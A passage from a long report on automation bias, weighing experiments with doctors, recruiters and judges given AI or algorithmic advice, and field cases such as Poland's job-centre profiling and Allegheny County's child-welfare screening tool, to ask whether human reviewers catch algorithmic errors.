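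The design leaves out most of the job. Participants typically judge between four and forty cases, so they don't reach the 45th file of the day. They can't lose a promotion for overriding the AI too often, and no trader's livelihood depends on their decisions. Planted errors make up 30% or even half of the recommendations in some of the medical experiments, compared with 5% in the licensing example. It isn't clear how these differences affect the results. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, which would make catch rates look too high, but participants with nothing at stake may also try less hard than an officer who has to sign the letter.

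### Doctors who received wrong advice

The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

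Doctors with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so some of those who avoided the planted errors may never have seen them.

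These doctors had twelve and a half minutes per case, slightly more than the licensing officer has, so a heavy workload can't fully explain missed errors. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. It also can't show how much the course helped, since every participant had taken it.

An earlier experiment with radiologists, by Dratsch and colleagues, found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but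 their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The key question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their answer to this question to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

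The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so 7% is not the share of AI errors that got through, and it is less reassuring next to the mammogram results than it looks. Comparing the 38 harmful switches with the 29 helpful ones is more useful, because it shows that switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good in this experiment. Under time pressure, harmful switches were about as frequent, at around 7%, but the resulting estimates seemed to be worse. The researchers had too little data left after filtering for a formal test, so both findings are only descriptive.

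Reviewers may miss some AI errors for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. If that holds generally, replacing the AI with a junior colleague who drafts recommendations would produce a similar problem, though the colleague would draft far fewer of them.

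There is also evidence that experiments with untrained participants exaggerate the effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the AI's advice. The survey's findings are a reason to be cautious about applying results from online workers to licensing officers, but wrong advice still misled the doctors and radiologists, who were experts doing fairly realistic tasks.

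By contrast, the randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found little sign that doctors in real clinics copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors catch errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

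### Recruiters, lenders and officials

The experiment closest to the decisions that regulators worry about comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

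They first recruited 528 members of the public to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work, and simulated a loan by playing a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" kind ignored both.

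Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic, so they could see when being a woman had lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers had also told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

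The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians.

Yet the professionals didn't follow the AI very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In a licensing office's log, officers would appear to override about 45% of such clear recommendations, and most auditors would take that as proof of independence. The AI's bias still affected the professionals' choices, because it shifted enough of them in one direction and the overrides did not cancel the shift. The professionals also earned no more than the group without AI, though most would have earned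 more by following the AI every time.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, without which a licensing officer, for example, has no way to improve. Both requests make sense, although the sample of volunteers was small.

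Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger deference. They asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each job. In most rounds, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality and used names and memberships to indicate race. With no AI, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference.

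This result probably differs from the European one largely because the reviewers faced a different kind of choice. When candidates are equally good, a reviewer has little reason to prefer one, and the recommendation breaks the tie. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had opinions about all three. A licensing officer is likely to be most at risk of following a biased recommendation in borderline cases, where the file gives no strong reason to disagree. Each of these decisions looks defensible on its own, so the bias would show up only when someone compared outcomes across many applicants.

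The 2023 paper *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found mixed evidence that people follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms their stereotypes, though researchers studying public officials often cite it as support for this claim. In two Dutch experiments with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave equivalent advice. In the second experiment, they followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants.

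Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal explains the difference. Shortly before the third experiment, the Dutch public had learned that authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, so civil servants were unusually alert to the issue. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can rerun the experiment without the scandal. The simpler conclusion is that civil servants can resist selective adherence, at least when algorithmic discrimination is in the news.

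Green, whose criticism of oversight policies appears earlier, ran several experiments on risk scores with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In one of them, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online workers predicted what criminal defendants would do if a court released them before trial. The workers were less accurate than the risk score even when they could see it, and they couldn't judge how accurate either they or the score had been. The score also led them to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

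In their 2021 experiment with 2,140 members of the public, seeing a risk score changed how much weight people gave to risk. In the pretrial setting, this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the government loan setting, people became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. The participants were not judges or loan officers, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But the mechanism is relevant to anyone who decides under a statute with several aims. A licensing officer who sees a score like "78" on every screen may start to treat avoiding complaints as the main purpose of licensing, even if every score is accurate.

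### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled experiments like these twice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, the arrangement "AI assists, humans decide" describes.

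The results use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. If officers' test scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.23. For decisions between fixed options, such as granting or refusing, this shortfall was 0.27.

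The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments that used the same kind of participants, the same screen and an equally accurate AI.

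| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, participants who overrode the AI added four more errors than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected far more errors than they added. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which fits these figures. If they are right, weak reviewers know less about the cases and are also worse at judging which of their own doubts deserve attention.

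The newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and found 1,955 results in 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. The pattern is strikingly similar to that in the first analysis, although the tools have changed almost completely and hardly any of the studies overlap.

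These averages weight every error equally and obscure wide variation between experiments. A review could lower average accuracy and still be worthwhile if it prevented a few disastrous errors while introducing some trivial ones. An authority that makes this argument should say which errors it means and check that its officers catch them. The averages also leave out accountability and hearings, which may justify a human decision even where it is somewhat less accurate.

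Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a language model and others only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study had 50 doctors, and those with the model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for the rest. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors with access to it gained little of its advantage in diagnosis. They may have overridden good advice, but they also had to decide what to ask the model, so some may never have obtained its best answer.

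The gap has since grown. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. The study did not test physicians reviewing the AI's diagnoses, but simple arithmetic shows how difficult that would be. If the AI and the physician made mistakes independently, only the AI would be right in 53% of cases and only the physician in 6%. A physician who overrode the AI in all of these cases would add almost nine errors for each one corrected.

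Real mistakes aren't independent, since everyone gets the hardest cases wrong, and the ratio would differ for easier cases. Still, a reviewer in this position needs a specific reason to override the AI, preferably a fact it didn't have, such as that the rival kiosk was behind the complaints about the ice-cream seller.

### Making it easier to disagree

The easiest way to help reviewers catch AI errors is to stop giving them extra work when they disagree with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to correct errors accepted more of them.

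This result is the best experimental support for the worry that requiring officers to log reasons only for overrides will discourage them from overriding. Finding the right number in a table took fairly little effort, yet it was enough to change people's behaviour, and justifying an override in writing takes considerably more. An authority could let officers flag a doubtful recommendation with one click and pass it to a colleague who has time to work it out. The authority would have to pay the colleague's salary, and the applicant would face some delay.

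### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Researchers have also tried making people commit to an answer before the AI's answer appears. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says earlier work showed that this kind of "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance. In the best-known test, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An organisation that chooses the software its staff prefer may therefore choose a version that does less to reduce over-reliance.

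Reviewers who give their own answer first can still abandon it when it is right, as the pathologists did with 38 of their estimates. Answering first also uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save, because the officer has to decide each case properly before getting any help. Where the AI is much better than the reviewer, people who become attached to their first answer will reject more good advice.

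If an authority used the method only for recommended refusals, to limit the extra work, officers would soon notice that the system had recommended refusing every file they had to judge blind. They would then know the recommendation without seeing it. The authority would have to mix in enough recommended grants that officers couldn't infer the recommendation.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are inconsistent. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. That comparison was exploratory, and it measured the gain over people working alone. Explanations could produce such a gain by persuading people to accept right answers, even without helping them notice wrong ones.

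The results may be inconsistent partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. An officer can check "Six complaints, pages 3 to 8" in a minute, and might notice that all six have the same author. "Unstable trading history" sounds like a reason, but the officer can't check it without redoing the assessment.

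The format of the AI's advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a model's advice to radiologists. The trade-press account *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with scans. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. One possible reason is that a radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan, whereas a list gives several plausible answers and little to check. A licensing system that only lists "possible grounds for refusal" might have the same weakness.

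The most promising recent result concerns warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors with AI training on six cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but the advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

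The researchers based the traffic light on the average of ratings from three other language models. This may explain why it worked when displaying a model's own confidence generally hadn't, since a model may be just as confident when it is wrong. But other AI systems therefore did much of the error detection, and the doctors acted on their warnings. That is a good use of AI, but weak evidence that people can supervise AI without such help. An authority would have to pay for three more assessments of every file, and if all four models misjudged market traders who move house, the light would be green when the officer needed a warning. Since the doctors saw both cues together, the trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

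### Training, bonuses and accountability

Training has helped less than organisations seem to expect. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours and still did much worse with flawed advice. A quick, cheap exercise did have some effect in the hiring experiment, where Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link race with status. Participants who took it first were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The experiment measured this effect within one session, so it is unknown whether a recruiter would still choose differently a month later.

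Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured about their participants. A week before the task, participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. However, the researchers did not assign people to be sceptical, and those who distrust AI may also be more careful in general. An authority that lectured its officers on the failings of AI might therefore lead them to override correct recommendations without making them more careful.

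Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect in the same experiment. The European professionals also had a financial reason to choose well. Most would have earned more by following the AI, but they often ignored it, probably because they didn't know which of their own judgements were wrong.

Accountability has better support, but the main evidence is old. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people using a simulated flight system, not a language model, made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts, but that doesn't show that a named officer will read the file. The officer has to expect someone to check the decision itself. If managers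 only check how many files officers finish, accountability may well make the review worse.

### Dividing the work

All these remedies still have the AI produce a complete answer and a person check it. Vaccaro and colleagues think this arrangement may be the problem. In 2024 they found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. By 2026 there were more, and dividing the work was associated with better results, whether measured against people alone or against the better of people alone and AI alone. Researchers did not design these studies to compare the two arrangements, so the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

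In a licensing office, the system might check the insurance certificate, the fee and the dates, while the officer speaks to the applicant and decides whether they are a fit and proper person to trade. The officer would see the complaints but no score or proposed outcome, and so would have to form their own judgement. This would take longer than signing recommendations, and the officer might decide less consistently than the system would.

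## What happens in agencies that use AI recommendations

Experiments leave out the daily caseload, the manager and the consequences of getting a case wrong. A few agencies that use recommendations every day have let researchers study their decisions, and the override rates vary widely. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than one result in a hundred, while child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations. The Pennsylvania review was probably much better, though mainly for reasons other than its higher override rate.

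### Poland's job centres

In 2014 the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reports in its article *Poland* that the reform covered job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. Software calculated each person's profile from 24 data points. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and the rest came from an interview. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work.

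About two-thirds of people were in the second profile, where job centres concentrated their resources. Around 30% were in the third, meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice the centres offered them very little. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on most of the available help.

Clerks could overrule the calculated profile, but early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Most lacked the time to consider each result, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The labour ministry had also given them conflicting instructions to use their judgement and to make decisions more uniform.

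It is unlikely that clerks changed so few profiles because nearly all were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. If the software put even one person in ten into the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes.

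Clerks in Polish job centres don't seem to have trusted the profiling tool much. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Someone who accepts a recommendation may have no time to argue with it. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, says earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on machines. It found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shaped how clerks oversaw the algorithm. A course on automation bias would probably have done little for clerks who already thought the tool was useless, but more time and a tolerant supervisor might have helped.

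Offices also differed in ways the national figure doesn't show. In many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. AlgorithmWatch adds that clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk could do this without an override by choosing a different answer from the list of 22 to get the desired profile, and the log would then record that the clerk agreed with the computer.

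Unemployed people could do little to make up for weak review, because the law gave them no right to learn how the system had profiled them or to demand human intervention. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that profiling replaced target groups defined in law with selection rules hidden inside an algorithm. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data it used. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

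### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of facts from government records into a score from 1 to 20. The higher the score, the more likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years, judging by past cases. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the tool, reports in a review of the research on it that staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day.

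Staff may disregard the score, but the county has made this harder when the score is high or low. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Under the rules described in the county's 2024 review, the software preselects "investigate" for the highest scores if a child under 16 lives in the household. It preselects "don't investigate" for scores of 12 or below if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either default, and the county says they regularly do, but it gives no current rate.

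Soon after the launch, a fault produced errors similar to seeded errors. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Staff saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high, though the zeros explained the high scores less often. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen between August 2016 and December 2017 and compared them with what staff did.

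Staff investigated 66% of the cases that appeared with a mandatory flag and overrode the flag in the other 34%. When the flag was a mistake, they overrode it somewhat more often, in 43% of cases, but still investigated the other 57%.

Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Staff seem to have noticed real problems, because more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The county states that investigators never see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly.

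The same three researchers later published a more careful analysis under the same main title. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) adjusted for the month, the type of allegation and the individual call worker. The result for scores that were too low held up well, but the result for wrong flags became less reassuring, because staff seemed to investigate wrongly flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. However, the data included only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so a difference of nine percentage points comes to about four families.

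If staff were worse at rejecting wrong flags than at spotting scores that were too low, the approval rule may be part of the reason. Staff could investigate a family with a low score without permission, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case. This fits the experimental finding that people accept more errors when correcting them takes extra work. Staff may also have been cautious for a good reason, since overlooking an abused child is far worse than making an unnecessary visit.

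The fault was not a proper experiment because it did not affect cases at random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that staff could see. Nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards, either. A more basic limitation is that "wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have displayed. Staff still had the correct records in another system, so they could notice a long history that the tool had counted as zero. If the tool had calculated a score correctly but nobody had recorded the violence in the home, those records would not have helped.

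De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records and the call itself contributed to the good results. Many staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Ten years after its launch, fewer staff are likely to have that experience, and the research can't show whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

### What caseworkers said about the score

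Interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors help explain how staff caught some errors. They relied heavily on details of the allegation that the tool could not use. For example, parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and past reports can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to the caller can recognise what is happening, much as the licensing officer did after hearing about the rival kiosk. In another case, staff attributed a high score to the record of a father who they knew was in jail and had no contact with the child.

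According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of the interviews, staff did not know which data went into the score or how the tool weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work this out, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, and they thought the county discounted their feedback. These staff could still catch errors because they knew a lot about families, but they had little way of knowing which kinds of case the tool handled badly.

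Overrides also reduced the racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's account of a related study. One worker said that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring cases, it would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap was 9 points instead of 15.

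However, the gap had also been 9 points before the county introduced the tool. The county's review cites later research in which the gap for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. The studies covered different periods and used different methods, and the county has an interest in the more favourable result. Despite this disagreement, it seems fairly clear that staff made the outcome more equal than the scores alone would have, though this doesn't show whether their individual decisions were more accurate.

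### Discussing the case before seeing the score

Researchers rarely hear what reviewers say to each other when they look at a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of mistreatment. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20. These teams were supposed to discuss each report before looking at its score, much as in the experiments where people judge a case before they see the AI's answer.

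The score changed only two decisions, both towards more intervention. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered how uncertain the evidence was. In the other, a score of 20 prompted the team to contact colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions.

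Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their view and never questioned them. They found mid-range scores, such as a 12, useless for deciding whether to investigate. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong, often saying that it placed too much weight on old records or lacked context. Some of these explanations were good. The tool did not use the current report, so its scores could not reflect an injury that had just been reported. But staff had only three hours of training and were sometimes wrong about the tool, for instance when they attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which it did not use.

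Teams averaged 12 minutes per report, only slightly longer than the licensing officer has per file, so the officer's workload doesn't necessarily rule out independent judgement. But the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more thorough.

These meetings are almost the opposite of the Polish job centres. If Douglas County logged a report as "score 3, not investigated", a reader might infer that the team had followed the tool, even though the team had decided beforehand. A Polish clerk's agreement would look the same in the log. A reader could tell the two cases apart only by knowing the order of events or having a recording of the discussion.

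The score's benefit to the county is less clear. Forming a view before seeing the score protected staff from a misleading one, but also made it easy for them to dismiss a useful one. At the time, about 35% of children with a score of 20 were removed from home within two years, so a team that rejected such a score wasn't necessarily making a mistake. But it should have had a better reason than a general belief that the tool's scores were too high.

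### Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions, such as depositing money with the court (cash bail). Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. Some also give a recommendation on whether to release the defendant, and the judge can reject either the score or the recommendation.

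Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. The data came from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, an NBER summary of the work. Judges there saw a risk score, a release recommendation and several reports on the defendant. When they overrode the recommendation, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

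A court's overall override rate would therefore mix a few valuable overrides with many harmful ones. The court can hardly let only a tenth of its judges override the software, but it could study what those judges do differently. A licensing authority with many officers could do the same.

Comparing the judges with the Allegheny staff is a little unfair to the judges, who appear to have done far worse but faced a much harder test. The Allegheny researchers asked whether staff noticed scores that a technical fault had distorted. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could improve on an algorithm that was working as intended.

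*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge received a risk assessment for some cases but not others. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. A court therefore can't justify the tool merely by pointing out that a human still decides, since the judge decided about as well without it.

Recommendations can change what judges do. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on Kentucky, which added bail recommendations to the risk predictions judges were already receiving. Judges' decisions changed even though the predictions stayed the same. With a recommendation, judges no longer have to work out for themselves what a "moderate" risk justifies, and they may also have some protection from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. An agency that describes its tool as only a source of information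 should therefore check whether the tool also recommends an outcome.

Kentucky judges followed the tool's recommendations more often in counties with a larger white population, according to research cited by Fogliato and colleagues. The judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, discretion narrowed the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced, but in Kentucky it contributed to a wider gap. Each agency therefore has to measure how human discretion affects fairness in its own decisions.

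Public pressure also affects whether judges override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, with little change in misconduct. Greater accountability to voters seems to have made the judges more cautious but no better at judging risk.

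Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found substantial gaps in research on how different judges respond to the advice. The Polish case therefore does not show that officials always end up following AI recommendations.

### Why these records are hard to read

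| Setting | Recommendation | Reviewer's power | Override rate | Did overrides help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish job centres | One of three profiles | Clerk could refuse the profile | Just under 1% | Unknown, and too rare to correct many errors |
| Allegheny County, 2016–2017 | Score from 1 to 20, with a flag for the highest risk | Staff could disregard the score but needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag | 34% of flags | Often when the score was too low; weak evidence for wrong flags |
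| Douglas County | Score from 1 to 20, shown after discussion | Team could disregard the score | No overall rate; the score changed two decisions | Unknown |
| Judges in one US city | Risk score and release recommendation | Judge could reject both | Frequent, with no single rate comparable to the others | Yes for about 10% of judges, no for 90% |

The last column is much harder to fill in because researchers can't see what would have happened under the other decision. When a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Similarly, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

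Child-welfare records have a similar gap. When a supervisor rejects a flag and the county doesn't investigate, the child may be safe, or someone may be hurting the child unreported. The data look the same in both cases unless another report arrives. Investigated families are also more likely to lose a child to foster care because officials are looking at them. Later removals are therefore an imperfect measure of which children were at risk.

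Researchers can partly overcome this problem by comparing lenient and strict decision-makers who receive similar cases. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The strict judge releases 800, and 130 of them miss court or commit another offence. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 do. If the lenient judge released the same kinds of people plus another 100, those extra defendants account for 50 failures. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50% for similar defendants whom the strict judge detained, had they been released.

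The estimate depends on both judges ranking defendants in roughly the same order. If the strict judge is tough on drug cases and the lenient judge is tough on violent ones, the extra 100 defendants are not a distinct group and the calculation can be misleading. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical tools for measuring overrides when researchers see only some of the outcomes. Most agencies that publish an override rate do no comparable analysis.

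An override can be right even when the score was also right. In Douglas County, teams declined to open new investigations in four cases because social workers were already in contact with the family or the parents had been referred to a counsellor. The children may well have been at high risk, as the tool predicted, but a new investigation might have added nothing. A researcher who checked only whether those children later entered foster care could count sensible decisions as errors.

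This happens because the official is deciding something different from what the tool predicts, as with complaints and fitness to trade. A child's removal from home within two years is only indirect evidence of whether an investigation is justified now. A bail judge may have lawful reasons to take a risk. The reviewer may also know facts that are missing from both the tool and the researcher's data, such as a caller's motive or that a relative has moved in.

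That argument can excuse almost any decision, because a poor reviewer can always claim to know something the data don't show. In the city the bail study covered, most judges' private knowledge did not improve the outcomes the researchers measured. A good log would record what the reviewer claimed to know in each case, so that an auditor could check whether it was true.

### Drug review at the FDA

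The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new medicines and many medical devices. Its AI tools mostly supply summaries, searches, analyses and drafts, so a reviewer may have no "approve" or "refuse" recommendation to override. This makes the FDA harder to assess than a job centre that uses three profiles, although the FDA's decisions affect far more people.

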